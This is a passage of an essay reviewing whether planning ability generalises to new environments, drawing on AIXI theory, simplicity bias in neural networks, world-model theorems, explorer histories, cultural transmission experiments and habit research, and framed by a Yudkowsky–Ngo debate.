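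In this example, a program written for the ordinary language needs only four extra bits to run in the dogmatic one. That difference would hardly affect a system that only predicts, because it finds out when it is wrong, but an agent doesn't find out what would have happened if it had taken a different action. The usual remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how probable it thinks each one is, and acts for a while as if it were true. But exploring can be harmful. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that explores enough to do well in the long run, but it has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

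The dogmatic AIXI is still a consequentialist and weighs outcomes perfectly, but it does badly because it holds a belief that it never tests. The result is therefore compatible with the claim that the structure of choice carries over to new environments, but it shows that an agent with this structure can still do very badly there. Leike and Hutter consider the languages in their proofs unnatural, and there is no reason to think that evolution or gradient descent would produce a dogmatic prior. Still, nobody has found a satisfactory way to define which languages are natural. They discuss one attempt, which looked for a stable average over all universal computers and failed because no such average exists.

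The third limit applies to predictors that a computer can run. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that a predictor which can learn every sequence with a description of up to *n* bits must itself take roughly *n* bits or more to describe. For any predictor, we can generate a sequence by writing down, at each step, the opposite of what it predicts, so that it is wrong every time. The program for this sequence is just the predictor plus a few instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence, even with unlimited data and computing time.

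Legg also showed that simple predictors can learn some extremely complex sequences. One short program can learn to predict any sequence that repeats forever, even if the repeating part is a million random digits long. His theorem rules out a short program that can learn everything, but short programs can still learn a great deal.

AIXI can have a short description because it predicts using a sum that nobody can compute. A buildable planner needs a predictor that can actually be run, and if the planner is to cope with every environment up to some level of complexity, the predictor will take up most of its description. This agrees with what Yudkowsky said about a large brain with a simple idea behind it. But it makes the simple part less impressive, because an agent's rule for choosing can carry over to a new environment while its predictions fail there. How often this happens depends on the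 environments. The sequences in Legg's proof are constructed to defeat one particular predictor, and the closest real-world equivalent is probably an opponent who knows exactly how the agent thinks.

### Do real networks prefer simple functions?

Neural networks might prefer simple functions even though they don't consider programs in order of length. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so the network could compute any of 2^128 functions, about 3 × 10^38. The researchers set its parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They estimated each function's description length by compressing its list of 128 outputs.

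The network was strongly biased toward simple functions. Each extra bit needed to describe a function roughly halved its probability, much as in Solomonoff's prior. Each extra bit also roughly doubles the number of functions, so the network was about as likely to compute a function of one complexity as of another. By contrast, a function picked uniformly at random from the 2^128 possibilities would almost certainly be complex. A common explanation for the bias is that a simple function leaves many of the network's parameters free to vary, so more parameter settings produce it.

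The researchers then trained the network on 64 of the combinations until it made no mistakes, and tested it on the other 64. To test whether the preference for simple functions mattered, they weakened it by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range. This second network still favoured the simplest functions by a factor of about 10^25 over the average, but that was too weak to offset the far larger number of complex ones. It did much worse than the first network when the true function was simple. Both networks did badly when the true function was very complex. A learner with no preference did no better than chance, as the no-free-lunch theorems predict.

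Mingard and colleagues saw a similar pattern with larger networks that classified handwritten digits and small photographs. They also found that training by gradient descent led to roughly the same functions as random sampling that kept only the samples fitting the training data. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* had reported the same result for many kinds of networks and data.

These experiments help explain why neural networks don't just memorise their training data. But the test cases came from the same source as the training cases, so the results don't show that a network would find the right rule for a different environment. The networks also didn't have to plan.

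Evolution may have a similar bias towards simplicity. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) reports that researchers have found this bias in the shapes of proteins and RNA, in models of financial markets and in many other systems where random inputs produce outputs. It takes the form P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b), where P(x) is the probability of the output *x*, K(x) is its approximate description length, and *a* and *b* are constants for the system. Because this is only an upper limit, it rules out common complex outputs but still allows simple ones to be very rare. So even if planning is simple, the formula doesn't guarantee that natural selection would easily find it.

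Evolution also had less room to store information than an AI system has, a point Ngo raised in the first conversation. Genes can't carry everything a person's parents knew about the world, so each child has to learn it again. Ngo said that if genes could carry much more, individual humans would be far less capable of novel tasks, and Yudkowsky agreed. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits, which is far too few to list the brain's connections one by one.

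Ngo thought this was an important difference between humans and neural networks. When Yudkowsky brought up handaxes and power stations, Ngo replied that the example works only if each generation has to learn new goals. A computer with a trillion bits of storage could hold five billion of the robot's tables. The genome had to be brief, but a large network learns a brief method only if its training favours one.

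### When a cheaper rule will do

In the experiments with 128 combinations, the network with the stronger preference usually settled on a function that was simpler than the true one. This could be a serious problem for a planner. If none of the robot's training maps has a dead end, the robot can reach the goal by stepping towards it and going round any wall in the way. This rule fits the training maps as well as the search program does, and if it takes 100 bits, it is 1,900 bits shorter. A learner that prefers short programs will strongly favour it. On the first map with a U-shaped wall, the robot will then walk into the U and stay there.

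| Program | Length | Work for each move | On a new map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of moves | 200 bits for each pair of map and goal | One look-up | Useless |
| Step towards the goal | 100 bits | One comparison | Works if there are no dead ends |
| Search | 2,000 bits | Up to 10^12 paths if naive | Works if the map is accurate and the goal within reach |

Showing the robot ten thousand more maps of the same kind wouldn't change this. Maps with dead ends eventually would, but at first a learner can add exceptions to the short rule. If each exception takes 50 bits, the rule with its exceptions is shorter than the search program until it has 38 of them. So the training has to include enough cases that the short rule gets wrong.

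Eric Jang, a roboticist, makes a related claim about real systems in *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021). He thinks that large amounts of varied data do more for generalisation than clever assumptions built into a model. He suggests training a system on many related tasks, each described in words, and then asking it to do a new one. He cites DALL-E, a program that makes pictures from text, which drew a banana performing stand-up comedy although he doubted that its training data contained any such picture. This is a rule of thumb, and he doesn't measure how many tasks are enough. The grid example suggests that generalisation depends less on the number of tasks than on whether simpler rules fail on them.

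Jang's advice is compatible with the finding that networks generalise because of a built-in preference. Varied data rule out functions that only work in some cases, and the preference then determines which of the remaining functions the network learns.

A network can also change its method without any new data. Jang describes a result known as grokking, from a workshop paper on small artificial datasets. A network that had learned its training examples perfectly still failed on others. After much more training on the same examples, it suddenly began to get the others right. Networks given more data needed less of this extra training. Such a change might let a network store much less information. For addition on a clock with 97 hours, a table of all the sums takes about 62,000 bits, whereas the rule, which is to add the numbers and subtract 97 if the total is too high, takes very few.

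Grokking supports the idea that training can move a network from memorising to a general rule. It also shows that the rule doesn't always come first, so a developer who stops training early may get a network that has only memorised its examples. But the new examples again come from the same narrow task as the old ones, and a network that learns to add in clock arithmetic won't necessarily be able to multiply in it.

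### Simple for whom?

Mingard and colleagues accept that too strong a preference for simplicity makes complex functions hard to find. They cite *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), in which Harshay Shah and colleagues found that networks can rely entirely on the simplest feature that predicts the answer and ignore more complex features that predict it equally well. Such a network fails if the simple feature stops predicting the answer. For example, a system that recognises stop signs only by their red colour will stop for a red advertisement, even though every stop sign in its training also had eight sides and the word "stop".

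So the preference for simplicity that Yudkowsky relies on can also undermine his argument. It helps a learner find a simple pattern that produces success and use it in new environments, but if a still simpler cue happens to accompany success in training, the learner will be led to that cue instead.

Simplicity also depends on the learner. In a programming language with a built-in command for finding the shortest path, the robot's search program might take 20 bits instead of 2,000. A network that runs each layer only once can't loop, so a 20-step search may need a separate copy of the machinery for each step. The table may then be simpler for the network, even though it is longer on an ordinary computer. The extra code needed to translate from one language to another has a fixed length, which becomes negligible only with enough data, and a real learner may never get that much.

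People and neural networks may also differ in their preference for simplicity. In *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in which people chose between two explanations for uncertain data. People tended to prefer the simpler one, even when this worked against them. Certain artificial neural networks did not keep the preference in that situation. The experiments weren't about planning, but they give a reason not to assume that what human brains found simple will be simple for an AI.

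### When "simple" implies "carries over"

When shortcuts have failed, we can infer from a pattern's simplicity that it will generalise. If a learner has encountered so many kinds of obstacle that every shortcut it can represent gets some of them wrong, and it has the resources to run a search, then a search program is the simplest remaining program that fits. That program will also work in environments that look quite unlike the old ones, provided the learner can map them accurately and still predict the effects of its actions. There are theorems on the separate question of whether an agent that succeeds this widely must have a model of its environment.

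Yudkowsky's reply to Ngo is therefore right about what can happen. A short program can carry over to environments where almost every old habit fails, and it doesn't have to reflect on itself to do so, since the robot's search program contains no description of its own reasoning. Ngo can still reasonably doubt that any particular AI will generalise this way, because its training may have left some shortcut in place and it has far more room than the genome to store separate answers.

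Human evolution probably met the condition better than most training does. Weather, prey, rivals and allies change in too many ways for a fixed list of responses, and the genome couldn't have held such a list anyway. But this is an argument about what evolution should have favoured, so it needs checking against what people do in environments their ancestors never saw.

Even where the condition holds, it applies only to the ability to plan. The search program takes the goal as an input, along with the map, and works equally well for any goal square. If the goal square was also the only green square in every training map, a robot that heads for the goal and a robot that heads for green would have behaved identically in training, and both would use the same 2,000-bit search program. To see which one training produced, we would need a map where the green square and the goal are in different places.

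## Must an agent that copes with new environments contain a model and a planner?

Any agent that chooses actions by their predicted outcomes needs a world model, an internal representation it uses to make those predictions, just as the search program needs its map of the grid. Researchers use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists uses that include predictors of what happens next, learned simulators, and models that generate observations and actions together.

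Perhaps an agent with enough good habits could manage without a model. A theorem that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, often cited as proof that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, shows only that the best regulator can respond to each state in a fixed way. A regulator that does the same thing in every state would meet that condition. Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind make a stronger case for a model, though not for a planner.

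### Changing the environment

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision in an environment whose parts affect each other. A causal model describes which variables affect which, and how strongly. For example, a pub near a football ground fills up on match days, when there are also posters in the street. A landlord who knew only that posters and crowds go together would send his extra barman home if somebody tore the posters down, even though the match would still bring a crowd.

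The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. The landlord's staffing, for instance, doesn't change how many fans come. Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop this assumption.
- The best decision depends on what the environment is like, and we know the utility function by which to judge it.
- Someone tells the agent what has changed, and it has to respond without further training.
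- The agent has low regret, meaning that its expected utility falls little short of the best possible. This must hold whichever variable someone changes, and also when chance decides which change occurs.

If an agent's regret is zero, we can reconstruct the complete causal model of everything that affects its utility just by watching its decisions, except in a few finely tuned environments. If the regret is small but not zero, the errors in the reconstruction are roughly proportional to the regret, and some weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to make decisions with low regret.

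The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an extra barman earns the landlord £30 if a crowd comes and costs him £10 if it doesn't, so he should call one in when the chance of a crowd is above 25%. We tell him that the police may close the road, which would keep everyone away, and we gradually raise the chance of closure. If he stops calling the barman when that chance reaches 50%, the chance of a crowd must then be 25%, so it was 50% with no threat of closure.

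Next we repeat this after telling him that the league has cancelled the match. He gives up when the chance of closure is only 17%, so the chance of a crowd without a match is 30%. If we tell him that the league has ordered a match, he doesn't give up until the chance of closure reaches 72%, which implies a 90% chance of a crowd. So matches bring crowds, and if nothing else affects both matches and crowds, there must be a match on a third of all days for the overall chance of a crowd to be 50%. We can work out this frequency just by watching whether he calls the barman.

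### Changing the goal

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and change the goal instead. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent can see which state it is in, can get from any state to any other, and never acts at random. A goal is either a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth *n* is the number of steps in the longest sequence.

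For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, for example, it does at least 90% as well as the best agent could. Someone who knows only what the agent does when given each goal can then estimate every probability in the environment, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

P is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and P̂ is the estimate. The error shrinks as the agent masters longer goals or fails less often.

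The smallest interesting case has two states, in which a door is either open or shut. A robot can push or pull. Pulling always shuts the door, but the door sticks, so a push opens it only 70% of the time. An experimenter who doesn't know this figure wants to infer it from the robot's choices. She gives the robot a goal that amounts to betting on whether ten pushes will open the door at most *k* times or more than *k* times. The robot announces its bet by its first move, a push for "at most" and a pull for "more than".

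The experimenter tries each *k* from 0 to 10. If each push has a 70% chance of opening the door, the door has a 35% chance of opening at most six times in ten pushes and a 62% chance of opening at most seven times. The best robot therefore bets on "more than" up to *k* = 6 and switches at *k* = 7. Dividing 7 by 10 gives her an estimate of 0.7. The exact match is partly luck, since any probability between about 65% and 74% would produce a switch at the same place. With a hundred pushes, that range would be about one percentage point wide.

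A worse robot makes the estimate less precise. If δ is 0.5, the robot may choose the less likely bet as long as it is at least half as likely as the better one, so it could switch at six, seven or eight. Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, for which the formula allows an error of up to about 0.2. With a thousand pushes, the error would be below 0.05 even if δ were 0.9.

This doesn't work for a short-sighted agent, whose goals must all be met on the next step. To get the door open at once, the robot only needs to know that a push works better than a pull. It would push whether pushing worked 70% of the time or 7%. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect short-sighted agent doesn't have to know any of the probabilities. Their proof uses an environment where every action has the same effects. Every choice is then equally good, so we can't learn the probabilities from the agent's choices.

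Richens and colleagues also tried recovering a model from agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As training increased from 500 to 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 to 0.034, with the goal depth set to 50. The method worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates an assumption of the theorem. However, the researchers had built a model into these agents, which the method recovered without access to the agents' internals, so the experiment doesn't show that agents built without a model will acquire one.

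*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that sometimes act at random. For the second group, δ must be below one half. Otherwise, the robot in the door example could toss a coin to choose each bet. It would win half the time, which is always at least half the best possible chance, and the experimenter would learn nothing from its bets.

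### What doesn't follow

Neither theorem implies that the agent has a goal of its own, because in both somebody else supplies the task. The experimenter chooses the robot's bets, and the robot would pursue any other goal she gave it just as competently. Ngo's planner, which prints a plan for whatever goal it receives, could satisfy the conditions of the 2025 theorem.

The model doesn't have to be small either. The experimenter recovers one probability at a time, and an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 of them. Yudkowsky calls only the rule for choosing simple, not the predictions.

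The agent also doesn't have to use its model everywhere, or at all. Richens and colleagues say they proved that the agent's behaviour contains a model, not that the agent plans with it. Suppose someone gives the robot a printed list of the right first move for each value of *k*. Anyone could work out from the list that a push succeeds about 70% of the time, but the robot would never calculate anything. As Cifuentes notes, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so a list covering every goal would be impractical, but the theorem doesn't rule one out.

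The theorems also cover less novelty than a trip to the moon involves. The 2025 theorem is about new goals in an unchanged environment. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge, including causal knowledge. The 2024 theorem covers changed environments, but only changes to existing variables. Rocket fuel would be a new variable to a person from the savanna, so the theorem doesn't cover that case. Even within one environment, an agent with a limited horizon may know nothing about rare events, which could be common elsewhere. We can infer that an agent that copes with many changes must know a lot about its environment, but not that a given agent will cope.

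### The ant on the beach

Some researchers think that clever behaviour owes more to the environment than people assume. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, described an ant walking across a beach. A drawing of its path would look complicated, but the ant is only heading roughly for its nest and going round obstacles, so the complexity comes from the beach. Simon suggested that human behaviour might be similar. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later argued that the world is its own best model, so a machine that keeps sensing and reacting does not need an internal one.

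The ant might do equally well on a beach it has never visited, without a plan. Its behaviour would carry over because the two beaches are alike in the one respect that matters, which is the kind of explanation Ngo proposed. It might get stuck behind a U-shaped wall for the same reason as the robot that always steps towards its goal. The theorems don't contradict Simon, because they require far more of an agent than pursuing one goal and coping with one kind of obstacle, which is all the ant does.

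The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has studied simple rules that people can use to make judgements. With one rule, take-the-best, someone can guess which of two German cities is larger. She goes through clues in order of reliability, such as whether a city is the national capital or has a football club in the top league. She bases her guess on the first clue on which the cities differ and ignores the rest.

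Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested take-the-best in 1999 on 20 real data sets, on subjects from house prices to the fertility of fish. They worked out the order of the clues from half of each set and tested the rule on the other half. Take-the-best was right 71% of the time, compared with 68% for multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together. Take-the-best used 2.4 clues on average and regression used 7.7. Regression had been slightly more accurate on the data used for learning, by 77% to 75%, but some of the patterns it fitted there were accidental.

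This is good evidence that ignoring information can help, but both halves of each set came from the same source. In Germany, the capital is also the largest city, so that clue is never wrong. If someone applies the German list to Australia, the rule picks Canberra over Sydney, which has more than ten times as many people, and nothing in the rule can detect the mistake. This is consistent with Gigerenzer's view that such rules work when they fit their surroundings, and that people have to pick the right one for each situation. In unfamiliar surroundings, a person can try several rules and see which fail, or she can work out in advance which ones should fit, but working that out requires some kind of model.

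### Is there a separate algorithm for general intelligence?

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, thinks people have something the ant lacks. In his 2023 essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, he argues that general intelligence is a distinct algorithm, which a system either has or doesn't have. He compares it to Turing-completeness, the ability of a computer to run any program given enough time and memory. Turing-completeness is also all-or-nothing, and even a very simple set of instructions can have it.

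Ruthenis argues that the world has many levels, each with its own rules. A ball doesn't behave like the particles in it, and knowing grammar isn't enough to work out how a story should end. People can form concepts at any of these levels and reason with them. He thinks an agent living in a world too big for it to represent in full needs the same ability, since it can't know what the next level it encounters will be like.

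Ruthenis explains in the comments that, for this, the agent must be able to represent anything and must have a planner that can use a new representation without practice. Suppose you had forgotten everything about noughts and crosses, and someone told you the rules and gave you an hour to think. He expects that you would easily beat an opponent who moved at random. You might see that the centre square is good before playing even an imaginary game.

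He is mainly making the claim about ability, one of the three in this debate. He says that the algorithm can serve any goal, that instincts can override it, and that people don't use it when they aren't concentrating.

The best reply comes from cfoster0, a commenter who debated Ruthenis under *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. cfoster0 argues that if there is a threshold, it is very low and computers crossed it decades ago. Programmers already have general planning methods, and AIXI is one on paper, but these methods alone haven't brought much improvement. Most progress has come from accumulating better concepts and techniques. On this view, other animals also remember, experiment and pursue goals, and humans differ from them because language and culture let humans pass on what they learn. Many skills that once seemed to need a general core, such as playing strategic games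 and understanding language, turned out not to need one.

Ruthenis answered that culture is useless to a creature that can't plan with the concepts it receives, so language and the algorithm must go together. Other commenters wondered why so few species have developed a sophisticated culture. One suggested that hands explain why humans did, since intelligence is more useful to an animal that can use tools.

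The noughts and crosses example doesn't settle this, because the player has forgotten one game but still remembers a lifetime of other games, rules and opponents, which is the sort of accumulated content cfoster0 has in mind. Ruthenis's view is also hard to test, because he accepts that a weak general intelligence would look from outside much like a good collection of specialised skills. The 2025 theorem provides little support for his view. In its formula, the model becomes gradually more accurate as the agent gets better, and the only sharp break is at the lowest level, between an agent that looks one step ahead and one that looks further. This fits a low threshold better than a high one, although the theorem is about models and Ruthenis's claim is mostly about the planner.

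The two views lead to different predictions about people. If cfoster0 is right, intelligent adults who arrive in a strange environment without its inhabitants' accumulated knowledge should often do badly there, however carefully they plan.

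## What does human success in new environments show?

Yudkowsky's main example, in his logged discussion with Ngo, is that humans went to the Moon even though they evolved for the savanna. Natural selection can't have favoured anyone for navigating in a vacuum.

Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, traces the puzzle of why humans have abstract intelligence to Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin. Wallace thought such intelligence was no use to ancestral humans, and concluded that a designer must have supplied it. Pinker instead argues that people evolved to live by reasoning and by sharing what they know. He adds that they can use metaphor to apply abilities that evolved for handling objects and other people to abstract subjects.

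NASA's engineers had to choose by predicted outcomes. In 1962 NASA had to decide whether to land on the Moon by sending one huge craft to the surface and back, or by sending a lighter one that would split in lunar orbit, with one part landing and later rejoining the other. Nobody had yet joined two spacecraft, even in Earth orbit, but NASA chose the lighter craft because its engineers predicted that the lower weight was worth the risk.

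Ordinary habits worked badly in orbit. In June 1965 the astronaut James McDivitt tried to fly his Gemini 4 capsule up to a spent rocket stage. He pointed the capsule at the stage and fired his thrusters, much as a driver would accelerate towards a car ahead, but the stage drew away from him. Forward thrust lifts a craft into a higher orbit, which takes longer to complete. To catch something ahead, a pilot has to drop into a lower orbit and climb back later. In December 1965, a crew that planned its approach using orbital mechanics flew to within about 30 centimetres of another capsule.

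Several things might explain why people can do this:

- **A general planner.** The brain contains a simple structure for choosing by outcomes, which works on any subject. This is Yudkowsky's explanation.
- **Accumulated culture.** Newton published the laws behind the crew's calculations in 1687, and NASA's engineers learned them at school.
- **Explicit reflection.** The engineers examined their own reasoning, noticed where intuition misled them and corrected it.
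- **Hidden similarity.** A capsule obeys the same physics as a thrown stone, and a space agency needs the same trust and division of labour as a hunting party.

These explanations are compatible, so we can't tell from the landing alone how much each contributed. It is also hard to treat the savanna as the engineers' training, because although their genes had changed little since then, every one of them had spent decades learning from books, machines and colleagues. If a developer trained one network on hunting and then a fresh network with the same design on rocketry, the second network's success would show that the design is good for learning many things, but not that anything the first network learned had generalised. The Moon landing is closer to this case than to that of a trained network facing a new environment.

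Yudkowsky can reply that evolution shaped the design, which reliably grows into something that plans. This supports his view, but we would learn more from adults who grew up in one environment and then had to survive in another without teachers.

### Explorers who starved

European explorers have been stranded in unfamiliar places so many times that Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, call it the lost European explorer experiment. Sir John Franklin set out in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage, with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. When food ran short, the men left on foot, and all died of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik, an Inuit people whose name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat", had found enough food there to live for almost a thousand years.

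Boyd and colleagues contrast Franklin with the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen, who spent two winters on the same island from 1903. Amundsen went looking for the Netsilik, and they taught him to sew clothes from skins, catch seals and drive dog teams. He then became the first to get through the Northwest Passage, and later relied on the same skills in his race to the South Pole.

*The Secret of Our Success* (Henrich, 2016) gives the example of Robert Burke and William Wills, who were stranded at Cooper's Creek, Australia, in 1861 and couldn't fish or hunt. They lived on fish that local people gave them and on nardoo, a clover-like plant. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills*, nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys the vitamin thiamine. The local Yandruwandha prepared the plant carefully to remove the enzyme, but Burke and Wills ate it raw, developed beriberi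 and died. Their companion John King was living with the Yandruwandha when a relief party found him.

These expeditions are flawed as experiments. Franklin's men may have had lead poisoning from their tinned food, and there were well over a hundred of them in a place where the Netsilik lived in small groups. The explorers also kept planning. Eating what the locals ate was a sensible way to stay alive, but Burke and Wills lacked a fact about chemistry that no amount of forethought would have revealed. The Yandruwandha didn't know the chemistry either, but they had a procedure that worked.

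Boyd and colleagues also describe a failure that illness can't explain, among the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years the group couldn't hunt caribou and caught few of the fish in the local streams. They remembered the tools and had good reason to want them, but couldn't work out how to make them. When migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back around 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once and their numbers grew.

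So the ability to plan isn't enough to make someone competent in a hard environment, or even to recover a known solution within a generation. This confirms the prediction that followed from cfoster0's view. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim about the rule for choosing, because a person can weigh outcomes properly and still starve because they lack accurate predictions. Using culture also seems to require planning. A seal hunter in the central Arctic felt inside the seal's breathing hole with a curved piece of antler to plan his thrust. Amundsen was also planning when he decided to find the Netsilik and learn from them, which was a much better plan than walking south.

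### A wheel that nobody understood

Culture might also explain some of the success that we credit to planning. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this at Lille in 2019 with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide in or out. Its speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and on where the wheel's centre of mass was at the start. Students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster and could see the previous student's last two attempts.

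The average speed on the final attempt rose from 124 metres an hour for the first student in a chain to 146 for the fifth. The maximum was about 154, so the chains achieved roughly 70% of the possible improvement. The researchers then showed each student ten pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster. First students got 4.6 right on average and fifth students got 4.5, so their understanding of the wheel had not improved.

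In another 14 chains, students could also write a theory for the next person, but their wheels were no faster. Most theories that mentioned a relevant factor mentioned only one of the two, and students who inherited such a theory understood that factor better and the other worse.

Students didn't place the weights at random, though, according to Olivier Morin, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History. He noted in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that they avoided arrangements that reduced both acceleration and speed, and said that imperfect understanding isn't the same as none.

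Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg. Over the first four generations, the participants' written theories improved, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Scores on the ten pairs of wheels were unrelated to wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues concluded that this test was flawed because it asked participants to compare wheels, when they had practised building them. They also noted that all the participants had studied some physics at school.

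An earlier experiment in *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) supports a mixed view. People and simple learning programs made virtual objects. Human reasoning contributed a good deal to new inventions, but groups produced more complex objects than anyone could make alone in the same time.

The wheel experiment has a more basic limit as evidence about new environments: the track and the aim are the same for the fifth student as for the first. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that copying works well in these conditions, but that someone who has to adapt a technique to new materials or a new purpose will often need to know why it worked. An experimenter could test this by asking the fifth student for the slowest wheel that still reaches the bottom. Two fast settings would be little help to a student who did not know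 why they were fast.

Similarly, NASA could test engines and capsules one at a time, but it couldn't send a thousand crews to the Moon and copy the methods of those that returned. Blind accumulation is therefore a much better explanation for nardoo preparation than for NASA's 1962 decision.

### Carrying a solution from one problem to another

If people's reasoning generalises across weak similarities, they should be able to apply the solution to one problem to another with the same structure. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak tested this in experiments published in 1980 and 1983. They asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Strong rays would also kill the healthy tissue they pass through, and weak rays would not harm the tumour. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

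Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road will explode if a large force passes, so he splits his army into small groups and sends them down different roads to arrive together.

About 10% of students solved the medical problem without any story. About 30% solved it when they had just read about the fortress, and about 75% did when the experimenters also hinted that the story might help. So nearly half of the students could apply the general's idea to the tumour but didn't think of doing so without a hint. In another experiment, students who had compared two such stories did better without a hint than students who had read one, probably because comparison drew attention to what the stories had in common.

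The fortress and tumour experiment seems to count against the idea that a shared structure is enough. The two problems are weakly similar in the way that matters, and most people needed someone to point it out. Ngo could say he would expect this. But the students who failed to retrieve that particular solution kept reasoning from means to ends, looking for another way to kill the tumour without killing the patient. Yudkowsky's claim is about that reasoning, so the experiment limits what he can claim it will achieve more than it contradicts him.

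Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed a larger body of research on what psychologists call far transfer, where practice in one skill improves performance in a distant one. The studies tested, for example, whether chess lessons help children with mathematics or whether memory exercises raise intelligence. In their 2017 and 2019 reviews, Sala and Gobet found that people got better at the tasks they practised and at very similar ones. Benefits to more distant skills were small, and they were roughly zero in studies that gave the comparison group another activity.

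The reviews show that expertise in chess is mostly specific to chess, but this doesn't establish that human thinking is a bundle of separate skills. The reviews concern whether training can improve a general ability, and a person might already have a general planner that chess lessons don't improve. Similarly, good eyesight helps a person read both maps and menus, even though reading more menus won't improve it.

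### Planning and habit

The best test of whether an agent is planning comes from research on rats. The test, called outcome devaluation, changes the value of an outcome, like the vouchers in the baker's case. In a well-known version published in 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Later, away from the lever, they gave the rats pellets followed by an injection that made them ill, until the rats no longer wanted pellets. Then they put the rats back with the lever and delivered no pellets.

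Rats that fell ill after eating the pellets pressed the lever less than rats whose illness had not followed the pellets. They had never fallen ill after pressing the lever, so a stored policy would have made them press as before. They seem to have combined two facts, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant.

In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 pellets with rats that had earned 500. After the food was devalued, the rats with less practice cut back their pressing, but those with more practice kept pressing for food they no longer wanted.

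People sometimes do the same. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009) had volunteers press buttons for two snacks, over either one day or three, and then let them eat one snack until they were tired of it. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing. But this effect is fragile. Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) ran five experiments and failed each time to strengthen people's habits by training them longer.

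In a 2019 experiment, Robert Hardwick and colleagues found a way to expose habits by limiting the time people had to respond. Participants practised pressing particular keys for particular symbols over four days, then had to learn new keys for some of the symbols. They pressed the right key when they had time, but often pressed the old one when they had to answer within roughly half a second. The same person could therefore respond by planning or by habit, depending on the time available.

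These experiments concern the second of the three claims, which is about use. A rat that plans in a box after 100 pellets may stop planning there after 500, so having the ability to plan doesn't guarantee using it. The experiments also suggest, though neither Yudkowsky nor Ngo discussed this, that an agent is likely to rely on habits most in places it knows well, because habits take practice. In an unfamiliar place, it may have to plan because it has no habits to rely on. The difficult cases are those that look familiar but aren't, such as McDivitt's rocket stage.

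Research on experts supports the same conclusion. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players chess positions for five seconds and asked them to rebuild them from memory. A master placed far more pieces correctly than a beginner when the positions came from real games, but had almost no advantage when the pieces were arranged randomly. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognise familiar patterns and immediately think of good moves from them, while beginners have to work through the possibilities.

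Gary Klein and colleagues later interviewed experienced fire commanders about decisions they had made at real fires. In about four-fifths of these decisions, the commander had recognised the type of fire and acted without comparing options. But commanders also said that they often imagined how a plan would unfold before ordering it, and changed it if they foresaw trouble. This is consequentialist cognition applied to very few options. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) found that as people got better at a variant of noughts and crosses, they looked further ahead. Expertise seems to reduce how many options people consider in some cases, but it can also increase how far ahead they look.

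### How consistent are people's choices?

Yudkowsky's explanation refers to coherence, so it matters how coherent people are. Syngjoo Choi and colleagues measured this in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014) by giving 1,182 Dutch adults 25 choices each. Each time, participants divided a budget between two accounts, and the computer then paid out one account, with a 50% chance for each. The budget bought more money in one account than in the other, at rates that changed from choice to choice.

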